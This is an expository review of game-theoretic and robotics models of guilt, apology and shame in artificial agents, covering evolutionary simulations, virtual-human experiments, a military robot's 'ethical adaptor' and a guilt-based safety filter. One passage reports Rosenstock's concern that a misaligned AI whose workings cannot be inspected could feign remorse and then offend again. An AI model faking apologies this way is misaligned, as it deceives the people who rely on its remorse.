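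This cost has a severe effect in a well-mixed population. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of social and non-social guilt in structured populations*, report these shares of time for the donation game with b = 2 and a guilt cost of 1.5:

| Checking cost | Social reformers | Unrepentant defectors | Plain cooperators | Non-social reformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 44% | 4% | 1% |
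| 0.1 | 24% | 73% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.5 | About 0% | About 100% | About 0% | About 0% |

A lone social reformer earns as much as the defectors around it unless checking reduces its payoff. In that case, it earns less than they do until it meets agents like itself, so it usually dies out before meeting any.

The costs of checking also expose social reformers to competition from non-social ones. When two reformers meet, both kinds behave the same way, but the non-social one avoids the cost. Non-social reformers can therefore replace social reformers, unrepentant defectors can replace non-social reformers, and social reformers can then replace the defectors if the costs are low enough. The population can repeat this cycle indefinitely. Non-social guilt lasts only briefly in each cycle because defectors replace it so easily.

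Social reformers are risk-dominant over unrepentant defectors when

γ + (Ω + 1)γ_s < (Ω − 1)(R − P)

For the case in the table, this permits a checking cost of up to about 0.68. But social reformers had already disappeared at 0.5, so risk dominance did not ensure their survival. They also did poorly when the guilt cost was low. With a guilt cost of 0.1 and no checking cost, they held the population 3% of the time, while the two kinds of pretender together held it 45% of the time.

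### Lattices and networks with hubs

Cimpeanu and colleagues then restricted which agents could interact. On a square lattice, each of 900 agents plays with and copies only its four immediate neighbours, and the edges wrap around so no agent is at a border. In a scale-free network, most agents have a few links and a few agents, called hubs, have very many. The simulation builds such a network by adding agents one at a time, with each newcomer more likely to link to agents that already have many links. These networks had 1,000 agents with four links each on average.

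Each agent started with a random one of the six strategies. The simulations ran for a million steps, and Cimpeanu and colleagues averaged the results over the last 100,000. They repeated each lattice experiment 30 times and each scale-free experiment 200 times, using ten different networks.

| Population | Benefit of 2 | Benefit of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | Social reformers do best at a guilt cost of about 1, and only if checking is cheap | More cooperation, but non-social guilt still fails |
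| Square lattice | Social reformers dominate at guilt costs from about 1 to 8 if checking costs 0 or 0.1 | Plain cooperators dominate at many costs, and social reformers dominate when guilt is expensive |
| Scale-free network | Similar to the lattice, with slightly less cooperation at a checking cost of 0.5 | More cooperation than on the lattice, and non-social guilt is common at all the costs tested |

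Non-social guilt also survived on the lattice, though less widely, at intermediate guilt costs when the checking cost was 0.1, 0.5 or 1. If checking is free, non-social guilt has no advantage to make up for being easier to exploit. The checking cost therefore disadvantages social guilt in every population, but on networks it also lets non-social guilt survive.

### Why clustering protects non-social guilt

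In a well-mixed population, a non-social reformer cannot avoid defectors. With the running payoffs and a guilt cost of 1, reformers in an even mix with unrepentant defectors average 13.5 per match, while the defectors average 28.

On a lattice, copying creates patches of neighbours with the same strategy. Suppose a patch of non-social reformers meets a patch of defectors along a straight edge. A reformer on the edge has three reforming neighbours and one defecting neighbour, so it scores 3 × 27 + 0 = 81. The defector opposite has one reforming neighbour and three defecting neighbours, so it scores 46 + 3 × 10 = 76. The reformer is now slightly ahead, and if the defector compares itself with that reformer, it will copy the reformer's strategy about 62% of the time.

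This protection is fragile because a defector with two reforming neighbours totals 112, more than any reformer near it is likely to earn. Defectors can therefore advance wherever the edge is uneven. Reformers do better near plain cooperators, since a reformer gets 31 from a match with a cooperator. Cimpeanu and colleagues found such mixed neighbourhoods in their simulations, and explain that reformers of both kinds can often survive with the help of clusters of cooperators.

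Hubs strengthen the effect because an agent's score on a network is the sum of its payoffs from all its neighbours. A non-social reformer with 20 reforming neighbours scores 540, while a defector with four links can score at most 200, even if it exploits a cooperator on every link, so agents around the hub have good reason to copy it. A defecting hub with 20 reforming neighbours would score 920 at first, but its neighbours would tend to copy it, and its score would fall to 200 once they all defected.

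Guilt's contribution is harder to determine in these simulations because clusters can support cooperation without it. Cimpeanu and colleagues mark this baseline in some of their scale-free results. On the lattice with a benefit of 4, plain cooperators, which never incur guilt, did best at many costs, so a high rate of cooperation there is not in itself evidence that guilt works.

Agents in a well-mixed population compare average payoffs, while agents on a network compare totals. With four neighbours, the same difference per match therefore counts four times as much when an agent decides whether to copy another's strategy. This stronger selection, rather than the network structure itself, could explain some of the difference between the two populations.

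### Recognising guilt in a partner

Social guilt requires an agent to know whether its partner feels guilt. Cimpeanu and colleagues make agents give up some payoff to learn this, and note that people often show guilt through posture as well as words. But in both models the information is always correct, so a reformer never mistakes an unrepentant defector for a guilty one or overlooks real guilt.

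The rule is also circular when two social agents meet. If each punishes itself only after seeing the other do so, neither will go first, and both will keep defecting. The payoff formulas assume that both punish themselves after the first round. The 2023 manuscript avoids the circularity by making guilt depend on whether the partner *would* feel guilty. An agent then has to recognise the partner's disposition before the partner has acted on it, which is harder than observing self-punishment.

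Pretenders in these models cannot avoid losing γ after every offence, which is the only reason a high guilt cost deters them. If a defector could display guilt without losing γ, then with the running payoffs it would get 46 from a reformer and 10 from another such defector, an average of 28 in an even mix. Reformers would average less than 15 whatever their guilt cost. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, likewise find that guilty apology evolves more easily when guilt is hard to fake.

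Sarita Rosenstock raised the same problem when Science News asked her about the 2025 study. She questioned what, other than paying money, would count as a verifiable cost for an AI. She said of a present-day chatbot that "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry", and that a misaligned system whose workings nobody can inspect might feign remorse and then offend again. She still valued the study as "an exploration of the possibility space" that identifies where guilt can and cannot last.

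Cimpeanu was more optimistic in the same article. He suggested that agents may be easier to trust if they seem to think as we do, and that groups of AI systems that can mutate or reprogram themselves might develop the functions of emotions on their own. The simulations don't test either suggestion, because the simulated groups include no people and the researchers supplied every strategy.

### What the self-punishment adds

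After its offence, a reformer punishes itself and starts cooperating. Only the cooperation benefits its partner, so the change of behaviour may account for most of guilt's effect.

Agents reform because the designers fixed in advance which ones would, not because they punish themselves. Pretenders take the same penalty for each offence and keep defecting. In the reinforcement learners described earlier, by contrast, the guilt penalty changes what agents learn to do by making selfish acts less rewarding. Self-punishment also leaves a pair of reformers worse off. With the running example's payoffs, they would get 28 each if they could reform without it, and they get 26 each if guilt deducts 2.

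The guilt cost separates reformers from pretenders. When it is set at 2, a reformer loses 2 per match and a pretender loses 20. Pereira and colleagues likewise explain that the guilt cost must exceed the cost of cooperation, because otherwise pretenders will exploit reformers. Self-punishment therefore serves in this model as a kind of entry requirement for cooperation rather than a motive for it.

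A reformer could also deter pretenders by going back to defecting when a supposedly guilty partner defects again. The reformers in these models cannot do this, which makes self-punishment more necessary than it might otherwise be. Neither study includes a strategy like tit-for-tat, which responds to what its partner does and needs no information about guilt. Over ten rounds with the payoffs from the running example, two tit-for-tat players get 30 each, which is more than two reformers each get. Against an unrepentant defector, tit-for-tat gets 9, only 1 less than a social reformer that checks for free.

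Agents in these simulations never defect by accident. Every reformer defects deliberately in the first round of every match, so the models show how guilt can end a planned offence. They don't show whether guilt can repair a relationship after a mistake. It might still help tit-for-tat players after an accidental defection, by prompting the offender to make amends before the other player retaliates.

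## Guilt shown through costly apology

Rosenstock and O'Connor modelled agents that sometimes defect by accident. Guilt makes these agents apologise so that their partners will cooperate again, a kind of repair that agents who only punish themselves and reform never attempt. Apologies that required no sacrifice would encourage fake remorse, so much of the model concerns what makes apologies credible.

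The model extends O'Connor's *The Evolution of Guilt* (2016), which considers how guilt can benefit the person who has it, both before and after bad behaviour. Before an offence, the prospect of guilt deters it. *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* (O'Connor, 2016) gives the example of a hunter who would feel guilty about keeping all the meat from a kill. The hunter gives up some food by sharing, but will get back more than that if the group returns favours, and will avoid punishment if the group punishes selfishness. If the group did neither, the hunter would just have less to eat.

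After an offence, deterrence has failed, but the costly amends that guilt prompts can still benefit the offender if they persuade others to forgive. The offender must also gain more from future cooperation than they lose by making amends.

### A repeated game with mistakes

Rosenstock and O'Connor use a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the numbers below follow theirs. After each round, the match continues with probability n, so it lasts 1/(1 − n) rounds on average. In each round, an agent has a small chance of doing the opposite of what it intended. There are five strategies:

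| Strategy | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Cooperator | Always tries to cooperate |
| Defector | Always tries to defect, and never apologises |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for the rest of the match |
| Guilt-prone | Plays like a grim trigger, but apologises after defecting and forgives partners who apologise |
| Faker | Always tries to defect, and apologises each time it does |

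Accidents are very damaging to grim triggers because one slip ends their cooperation for good. If accidents happen 1% of the time and matches last 20 rounds on average, two grim triggers earn about 35 each, while two guilt-prone agents each earn almost the 40 they would get from perfect cooperation.

Fakers threaten this arrangement by exploiting partners who forgive, though guilt may be hard to fake. The economist Robert Frank argued that moral emotions evolved as honest signals of an intention to cooperate. But as O'Connor points out, guilt has no typical facial expression or posture, unlike fear or anger, so nobody can identify a guilty person just by looking. Rosenstock and O'Connor therefore assume that guilt is only partly hard to fake. Partners always believe a guilt-prone agent's apology, and they believe a faker's with probability p.

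The other defence is to make apologies costly. The cost can be a punishment that the offender accepts, self-punishment or a payment to the victim.

### When an apology is worth its cost

Suppose a cooperative agent defects by accident, and its partner will defect for the rest of the match unless the agent apologises. Each will earn 2 per round if the agent apologises and 1 if it doesn't, so, barring further accidents, the apology gains the agent 1 for every remaining round. An apology that costs 4 is worth making with five rounds left but not with three.

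If an agent fakes an apology and its partner believes it, the agent exploits the partner once more, earning 3 instead of 1, and then has to apologise again. Each successful fake apology therefore gains the agent 2, however long the match lasts.

| Rounds left | Gain from a sincere apology | Gain from a successful fake apology | Costs worth paying only for the sincere agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
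| 3 | 3 | 2 | Between 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | Between 2 and 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 2 | Between 2 and 20 |

In a long relationship, a wide range of costs can separate sincere agents from fakers. In a very short one, no cost can.

An apology can cost less and still deter fakers if guilt is harder to fake. When partners believe only half of fake apologies, a fake one gains 1 on average, so any cost above 1 makes it a net loss. O'Connor gives the example of a worker who is paid one cupcake a day and steals an extra one. Offering to clean the whole factory makes sense if he wants to keep his job for years, but not if he plans to steal again tomorrow. If his employer can partly tell whether he feels guilty, cleaning the floor of one room may be enough.

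### How much cost guilt-prone agents need

Fakers in the model apologise after every defection, even when apologising doesn't benefit them. To stop a few fakers from spreading, the cost of apologising only has to make their payoff lower than that of the guilt-prone agents around them.

The payoff formulas in the paper give a simple condition for this if we leave out accidents. Two guilt-prone agents earn 2 per round. A faker earns 1 − c per round, where c is the cost of apologising, plus an extra 2 in each round when its partner still trusts it. That trust lasts 1/(1 − np) rounds on average, so the faker earns less when

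c > 2(1 − n)/(1 − np) − 1

The table shows the cost that apologies must exceed:

| Average length of match | Partners believe 80% of fakes | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10 rounds | No cost needed | 0.05 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 20 rounds | No cost needed | No cost needed | 0.03 | 1 |
| 50 rounds | No cost needed | No cost needed | No cost needed | 1 |

Longer matches help because a guilt-prone agent stops cooperating once it disbelieves an apology, so a faker who is caught loses that cooperation for all the remaining rounds. If fakes always succeed, longer matches don't help. The faker then earns 3 − c per round, where c is the cost, while guilt-prone agents earn 2, so the faker earns less only if the cost is above 1.

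### How often guilt evolves

A strategy that can resist a few newcomers may still be unlikely to take over. Defectors can always resist a few guilt-prone agents, which cooperate in the first round and get nothing in return. The social reformers described earlier avoid this loss because they start by defecting. Faking can never last by itself when apologies are costly, because plain defectors replace fakers as they replace pretenders.

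Rosenstock and O'Connor simulated 10,000 populations for each setting to find out how likely guilt was to take over. Each population started as a random mixture of cooperators, defectors, guilt-prone agents and fakers. Matches lasted 20 rounds on average, with accidents 1% of the time. Every population headed towards being either all guilt-prone or all defectors.

| Change | Effect on how often guilt-prone agents took over |
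|---|---|
| Fake apologies succeed less often | More often |
| Apologies cost more, and 95% of fakes succeed | Most often at a cost of 0.4, out of the costs tested |
| Apologies cost more, and 90% of fakes succeed | Most often at a cost of 0.2 |
| Apologies cost more, and fakes succeed less often than that | Less often |
| Apologies cost more for fakers only | More often |
| Matches last longer | Generally more often |
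| Grim triggers join the population | More often if apologies are cheap, less often if they are expensive |

Grim triggers help guilt-prone agents at low costs because they hurt defectors and fakers. At higher costs, grim triggers do so well that they take over instead of the guilt-prone agents.

Guilt evolves most often when the cost of apologising is higher than the minimum needed to resist a few fakers. With 20 rounds and fake apologies that succeed 95% of the time, that minimum is just above 0.03, but guilt evolved most often at 0.4. This is probably because fakers can make up a large share of a random starting population, so guilt-prone agents meet them far more often than when fakers are rare.

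Rosenstock and O'Connor conclude that apology costs hinder guilt unless fakers are very convincing. This result depends partly on which defections incur the cost. The paper describes guilt-prone agents as apologising after accidental defections, but its formulas apply the cost to every defection, including retaliation against a defector. At a cost of 0.4, when two guilt-prone agents play each other, apologies reduce each agent's earnings by only 0.08 over an average match, because accidents are rare. Against a defector, they reduce a guilt-prone agent's earnings from about 19.2 to 11.7.

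Nearly all the harm therefore comes from apologising to partners that don't deserve it. A designer could avoid this by having agents apologise only for unprovoked defections, much as agents with social guilt feel none for offences against unrepentant defectors. Costly apologies might then evolve more easily than they do in these simulations.

The guilt-prone strategy also combines apologising with forgiving, though an agent could do one without the other. Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge that they do not explain how the two became linked. Designers can build both into an agent, but an agent gains nothing by apologising to partners who never forgive.

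### People playing against remorseful faces

In the simulations, partners believe guilt-prone agents by assumption. Experiments with virtual humans, computer characters with animated faces, have tested whether displays of guilt affect real people. In *Expression of Moral Emotions in Cooperating Agents* (de Melo, Zheng and Gratch, 2009), 28 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for imaginary prison sentences. Each played 25 rounds against each of two virtual humans, in random order.

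Both virtual humans chose their moves in the same way. They played randomly for five rounds, using the same sequence of moves, and then played tit-for-tat. One kept a neutral face throughout. The other reacted to each outcome:

- After mutual cooperation, it showed gratitude.
- If it defected while the participant cooperated, it showed remorse, with blushing cheeks.
- If the participant defected while it cooperated, it showed anger, reproach or distress, depending on the previous rounds.
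- After mutual defection, it usually showed distress.

| Measure | Expressive face | Neutral face |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the participant cooperated, out of 25 | 16.6 | 12.9 |
| How human-like it seemed, from 1 to 6 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| How much it seemed to consider the participant's welfare, from 1 to 6 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Participants who preferred to play with it | 15 | 9 |

Participants cooperated in about two-thirds of rounds with the expressive face and about half with the neutral one. The differences in cooperation and human-likeness were statistically significant, but the difference in perceived concern was not.

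De Melo and colleagues suggest that participants inferred from the expressions that the virtual human was willing to cooperate, and that the expressions also acted as rewards or punishments for participants' own moves. People may also have sympathised more with a character that seemed more human. The researchers think some of the influence may have been unconscious, because participants did not rate the expressive character as significantly more considerate. However, many participants mentioned emotions when explaining which character they preferred.

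The experiment can't isolate the effect of remorse, because the same character also displayed gratitude, anger, reproach and distress. A neutral face is also a weak comparison, since people might respond better to any lively face.

Later experiments dealt with this second problem by comparing patterns of emotion. A cooperative agent smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting the participant, while a competitive agent did the reverse. *Bayesian Model of the Social Effects of Emotion in Decision making*, which summarises this series, reports that people cooperated more with agents whose displays suggested a wish to cooperate, although all the agents chose their moves in the same way. It also describes a display of guilt as an apology that helps the offender avoid reprisals.

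One explanation for this result is "reverse appraisal", in which people work backwards from an expression to the goals behind it. A smile after exploiting someone suggests that the agent wanted to exploit them, while regret suggests that it would rather have cooperated. People interpret the expression in light of the outcome, so a display of guilt could influence them even if guilt has no distinctive facial expression.

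People may respond less to these displays when they know a computer is producing them. In one experiment, participants cooperated more with virtual humans that showed cooperative emotions than with those that showed competitive ones, but the difference was significant only when the virtual humans represented people rather than programs.

### Displays that cost nothing to copy

In the 2009 experiment, once the random rounds were over, the virtual human's remorse accurately signalled that it would cooperate in the next round. It showed remorse only when it had defected and the participant had cooperated, and its tit-for-tat strategy then copied the participant's cooperation. Its defection was always retaliation for the participant's defection in the previous round. The display may have helped participants who had returned to cooperation keep cooperating after one last retaliation.

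But a program that always defects could display the same blushing face. The experiment didn't include such a program, so it doesn't show how long people would keep trusting one.

Rosenstock's point about chatbots applies to software agents in general. A faker can copy a standard message or image of remorse at no cost. This corresponds to the 100% column in the table above, where only a sufficient cost gives protection, however long the relationship.

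An internal guilt penalty of the kind used in reinforcement learning can't serve as the cost of an apology, because other agents can't see it and the designer of an agent that fakes guilt can leave it out. The apologising agent has to give up something of value in the game, and others must be able to verify this. Paying the victim would meet both requirements if the victim can verify the payment, and would also repair some of the harm.

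Partners could also keep a record of broken apologies, which the guilt-prone agents in this model don't do. Suppose each agent forgives only one offence per match. A faker whose first apology succeeds earns 3 in each of the first two rounds and 1 in every later round, a total of 24 over 20 rounds. Two guilt-prone agents would earn 40 each without accidents, so faking earns less even if apologising carries no penalty. If accidents happen 1% of the time in each round, a sincere agent has less than a 2% chance of offending by accident more than once in 20 rounds.

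This defence fails if a faker can escape its record by returning under a new name or finding new partners, because it can then start again with a costless apology each time. Agents would then need either lasting identities or apologies costly enough to make each new start unprofitable.

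## Guilt as distance from a moral standard

An agent can also judge its own act against a moral standard, without estimating what its partner expected or showing remorse to anyone. Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor (2013), in *Moral Guilt*, built agents that value each outcome of a game in two ways. One value is the agent's own payoff. The other is the outcome's "ideality", meaning how well it fits the agent's moral values. Guilt is the gap between the ideality that the agent could have achieved and the ideality of what happened:

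guilt = highest ideality the agent could have brought about − ideality of the actual outcome

U = own payoff − k × guilt

where k is the weight the agent gives to guilt. The comparison holds the other player's move fixed, so an agent incurs no guilt for a bad outcome that it could not have improved.

Gaudou and colleagues tried two standards of ideality. One comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that moral preferences aim at the greatest total utility, so ideality is the sum of everyone's payoffs. The other comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible, so ideality is the lowest payoff any player gets.

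With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two standards give very different guilt:

| Outcome (your payoff, the other's) | Sum of payoffs | Guilt under Harsanyi's standard | Lowest payoff | Guilt under Rawls's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (3, 3) | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| You exploit the other (5, 0) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The other exploits you (0, 5) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both defect (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

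Under Harsanyi's standard, mutual defection brings the most guilt, because you could have raised the total payoff from 2 to 5 by letting the other player exploit you. Exploiting a cooperator brings less guilt, because it lowers the total by only 1.

Under Rawls's standard, exploiting a cooperator brings the most guilt and mutual defection brings none. A cooperator who meets a defector also incurs some guilt, because it receives the lowest payoff, 0, and could have raised the lowest payoff to 1 by defecting. Most people would not describe a response to having let oneself be exploited as guilt.

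The guilt weight k at which cooperation becomes the better choice follows from the table:

| Standard | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi (sum of payoffs) | Above 2 | Above 1/3 |
| Rawls (lowest payoff) | Above 2/3 | No weight is high enough |

An agent with Harsanyi's standard and a weight k above 2 cooperates with everyone. With k between 1/3 and 2, it cooperates with defectors and exploits cooperators, as some agents with a social value orientation (SVO) do. The two models match because the best available ideality depends only on the other player's move, so subtracting it never changes which of the agent's own moves is better. The agent therefore chooses as if it weighted its own payoff by 1 + k and the other's by k, which corresponds to an SVO angle θ with tan θ = k/(1 + k). A weight of 2 gives 33.7°, the threshold found earlier, and the angle never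 exceeds 45°, however large k is.

An agent with Rawls's standard and a weight above 2/3 is a conditional cooperator. In this game, its utilities match those of inequity aversion with β = 0.6k and α = 0.2k. People often behave similarly. *Aversion to norm-breaking* (López-Pérez, 2008) proposed a game-theoretic model to explain, among other things, why participants in experiments cooperate against their material interest but do so reciprocally.

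### Learning from a partner's record

Gaudou and colleagues simulated one agent for each guilt weight from 0 to 10, in increments of 0.1. On each of 5,000 steps, the program paired the agents at random to play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Any two agents would therefore have met about 50 times.

The agents learn by fictitious play. For each partner, an agent records the share of past encounters in which that partner cooperated. It treats this share as the probability that the partner will cooperate next time and picks the move with the higher expected utility. It chooses without any record of the partner at their first meeting, and it cannot see how guilt-prone the partner is.

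Suppose an agent with Rawls's standard and a weight of 1 has met a partner eight times. If the partner cooperated six times, the agent's expected utility is 1.25 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. If the partner cooperated only four times, the expected utility is 0.5 for cooperating and still 1 for defecting, so the agent defects.

Under Harsanyi's standard, learning made no difference. Agents with a weight below 1 always defected, and those with a weight above 1 always cooperated. The less guilt-prone agents earned more, because they got 3 from each guilt-prone partner while that partner got 0. Since 90 of the 101 agents had weights above 1, a defector would have averaged about 2.8 per round and a cooperator about 1.8.

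Learning was irrelevant there only because of the payoffs. In the game that Gaudou and colleagues used, the threshold is 1 against both cooperators and defectors. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2 against cooperators and 1/3 against defectors, and an agent with a weight of 1 would cooperate only if it thought its partner was less than two-thirds likely to cooperate.

Under Rawls's standard, the more guilt-prone agents earned more than those without guilt, and their choices depended on both their weights and how many times they had played. Early rounds matter under the formulas. If one agent cooperates and the other defects at their first meeting, each copies the other's move at the second. Each has then seen the other cooperate in one of two meetings, which is enough for lasting cooperation if both have weights above 2.

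But if both agents defect at first, neither sees the other cooperate, so both should keep defecting however heavily they weigh guilt. Gaudou and colleagues report that 20 repetitions of the simulation gave the same results despite the random first moves, which is hard to reconcile with the learning rule they describe.

Gaudou and colleagues conclude that Rawlsian values emerge "from an evolutionary point of view". The experiment doesn't support this, because no agent copied or replaced another. In addition, 95 of the 101 agents had a weight above 0.5, the minimum for cooperating with a reliable cooperator in the game. Guilt-prone agents therefore rarely met a partner who was bound to defect. Gaudou and colleagues left it to future work to find out how many guilt-prone agents a population needs.

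Lorini and Mühlenbernd (2018) later added evolutionary competition to the Rawlsian model. They found that strong sensitivity to the fairness norm is beneficial in the long term if agents have time to settle into mutual cooperation. Cooperation and sensitivity to the norm could also evolve together in a population that began with only defectors.

### A robot that loses its weapons

Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, applied guilt to the control of a military robot. The robot's moral standard is a set of limits on the harm an attack may do. Pereira and colleagues took their counter and threshold from this design.

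Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the rule in detail. Before firing, the robot estimates the damage to civilians and their property. Afterwards it assesses the actual damage, and its guilt rises if the damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin. Criticism from human operators can also raise it. The increase is a weighted sum of four kinds of harm, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the mission becomes more important:

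| Harm | Weight in the demonstration |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 |

The robot's guilt never falls during a mission. The robot loses the use of each class of weapon when its guilt passes that class's threshold, which is lower for more destructive weapons. At the maximum level of guilt, it loses all its weapons but can still carry out reconnaissance. The weapons stay disabled until a review after the mission, unless an operator takes responsibility for overriding the system.

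In a computer simulation, an unmanned helicopter bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian harm. The attack killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a building. Arkin and colleagues counted each underestimate as one step, and the mission was of medium importance, with a factor of 0.75, so guilt rose by

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This disabled the bombs. The helicopter attacked its next target with missiles and again killed more noncombatants than it had predicted. Guilt reached the maximum of 100, and the system disabled every remaining weapon.

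The demonstration shows that the program follows its rule, but not that guilt reduces civilian deaths, because the designers chose the events and numbers themselves and did not compare the robot with one that lacked guilt. Arkin and colleagues call it a proof of concept and describe the weights as arbitrary. They had not yet built the part of the design that would use the review to add new prohibitions.

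IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* objects that such a system activates only after the weapon has done something terrible. In the full design, a separate component, the ethical governor, checks each attack beforehand and blocks those that break its rules, so guilt is a backup for when that check fails. But the robot never considers future guilt when deciding whether to fire. Gaudou and colleagues' agents do, so guilt can deter them from a first offence.

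In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to extend the approach to emotions such as compassion and to robots that care for children or elderly people.

### Mechanical guilt

In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) propose a filter between any controller and the machine it controls. For each norm, such as keeping a safe distance, the designer writes a function that is negative when an action breaks the norm, and more negative for worse breaches. The filter adds up the breaches, weighted by importance, to get a violation score D. It then changes the controller's intended action, balancing a small change against a low score.

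"Mechanical guilt" is the discounted sum of these scores over time:

G = D_0 + γD_1 + γ²D_2 + …

where D_0 is the score at the start and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The filter responds to violations, not to the accumulated total, so past guilt has no effect on what the machine does. Batzorig and colleagues intend the total as a signal for human overseers to monitor.

The discounting is poorly suited to this purpose because the signal becomes less sensitive the longer the system runs. If γ is 0.95, a breach at step 50 adds only about 8% as much guilt as the same breach at the start.

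Their main test used four simulated agents moving towards separate goals in a shared space, where their paths often crossed. Batzorig and colleagues ran 200 episodes and compared filters with different sets of norms:

| Norms in the filter | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed | Mechanical guilt (no filter = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 18.7% | 96.4% | 1.00 |
| Each agent's own conduct | 17.9% | 95.8% | 0.92 |
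| Also the distance between pairs | 3.1% | 92.2% | 0.18 |
| Also a norm against group deadlock | 2.4% | 91.5% | 0.13 |

The filter made the agents keep their distance, though they completed slightly fewer tasks. This tests collision avoidance, not whether guilt can make agents give up what they would gain by exploiting others. The drop in guilt is also weak evidence of success, since the filter directly reduces the violations that make up the guilt score.

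Other parts of the framework remain proposals, including a version that acts more cautiously when it is unsure whether an action is acceptable, and a long-term goal in which expected guilt approaches zero as the system keeps running. Under the formula above, guilt never falls, so a system could meet that goal only by never breaking a norm. Batzorig and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared the filter with the best existing safety methods.

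### Where the standard comes from

In all these models, the designer supplies the standard, and guilt pushes the agent towards it whether it is good or bad. Gaudou and colleagues kept the game, guilt formula and learning method the same, and guilt-prone agents did better or worse than guiltless ones depending on the standard.

Small changes to a standard can reverse its effect. Gaudou and colleagues give a general form of Harsanyi's standard that lets an agent count some players' payoffs for less than others'. If an agent in the running example counts its partner's payoff at half its value, exploiting a cooperator has an ideality of 5 and mutual cooperation has an ideality of 4.5. The agent would then incur guilt for cooperating, and a higher guilt weight would strengthen its preference for exploiting its partner.

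The robot's standard contains judgements that many people would dispute. The attack that added 57.75 to its guilt would, with the same deaths, have added 77 on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance. A standard can also be too narrow. In the collision experiment, agents whose norms covered only their own conduct came close to colliding almost as often as agents with no filter.

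Designers also cannot simply adopt the correct standard from philosophy, where theories conflict. Suppose an agent must choose between taking 10 and leaving another agent 2, or taking 3 and leaving the other 3. It incurs guilt for the equal division under Harsanyi's standard and for the unequal one under Rawls's. *Rawlsian “Justice” and the Evolutionary Theory of Games* argues that Rawls's rule of raising the lowest payoff is incompatible with Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) proposes replacing the foundations of both theories with an evolutionary account of how fairness norms arose. Gaudou and colleagues also note that Rawls was writing about goods such as basic liberties, opportunities and income, which the payoffs of a single game do not capture.

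The agent could instead learn its norms. Batzorig and colleagues suggest using human feedback, or a language model that judges whether an action is acceptable, but they have tested neither. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a project on robots that must reconcile the conflicting results of several ethical frameworks. These approaches give the designer less to specify, but someone still has to choose whose feedback or which frameworks to use.

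Even an agent with a good standard needs a lot of information to apply it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent can read from the payoff table what each player would have received for each of its moves. But in a longer game such as Cleanup, an agent that stayed in the apple field would have to estimate how many more apples would have grown if it had cleaned the river, and who would have eaten them.

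## Shame: reacting to how others judge the agent

An agent that judges itself by its own moral standard incurs guilt even if nobody else knows what it did. Shame, as defined earlier, requires other agents to see, condemn or punish the act.

Modellers have given shame much less attention than guilt. Battigalli and Dufwenberg developed a general formula for guilt, and O'Connor's overview describes three branches of evolutionary research on it. Of the simulations described so far, only Shen's includes shame. In *Moral Emotions and Partnership*, Bracht and Regner (2011) measured both emotions in an experiment but wrote formulas only for guilt.

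Battigalli (2008), in *Guilt, Shame, and Games with Belief-Dependent Preferences*, outlines how shame could fit into the same theory as guilt aversion. An agent with shame preferences dislikes it when others think that it is bad or that it chose a bad action, so its utility depends on what they have learned by the end of the game. A simple way to write this is

U = own payoff − s × p

where p is how likely another agent thinks it is that the first agent did wrong, and s is the penalty when the other agent is certain. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, exploiting a cooperator who sees what happened is worth 5 − s, so cooperating is better once s is above 2. If nobody can find out, p is 0 and exploiting is worth the full 5.

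### Shame and punishment in a public goods game

The economists Bowles and Gintis connect shame with punishment in their 2002 working paper *Prosocial Emotions*. They use a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot. Fehr and Schmidt also analysed this kind of game.

Suppose four players have 10 tokens each, and every token in the pot pays 0.5 to each player. If all four contribute everything, each finishes with 20, and if nobody contributes, each finishes with 10. A free-rider among three full contributors keeps its 10 tokens and gets 15 from the pot, so it finishes with 25, which is 5 more than if it had contributed everything.

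Bowles and Gintis give their players five motives: material payoff, altruism, reciprocity, guilt and shame. The following formula for two players is a simplified illustration, not their own notation:

U = own payoff + (a + r × kindness) × other's payoff − g × shortfall − s × fine

| Term | Motive | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Self-interest | Earnings from the game, minus any fines and the cost of fining others |
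| a | Altruism | Gives the other's payoff a fixed weight |
| r × kindness | Reciprocity | Raises that weight if the other contributes more than the norm, and lowers it if the other contributes less |
| g × shortfall | Guilt | Penalises the agent for contributing less than the norm, even if nobody reacts |
| s × fine | Shame | Adds a further loss for each point that others take away as punishment |

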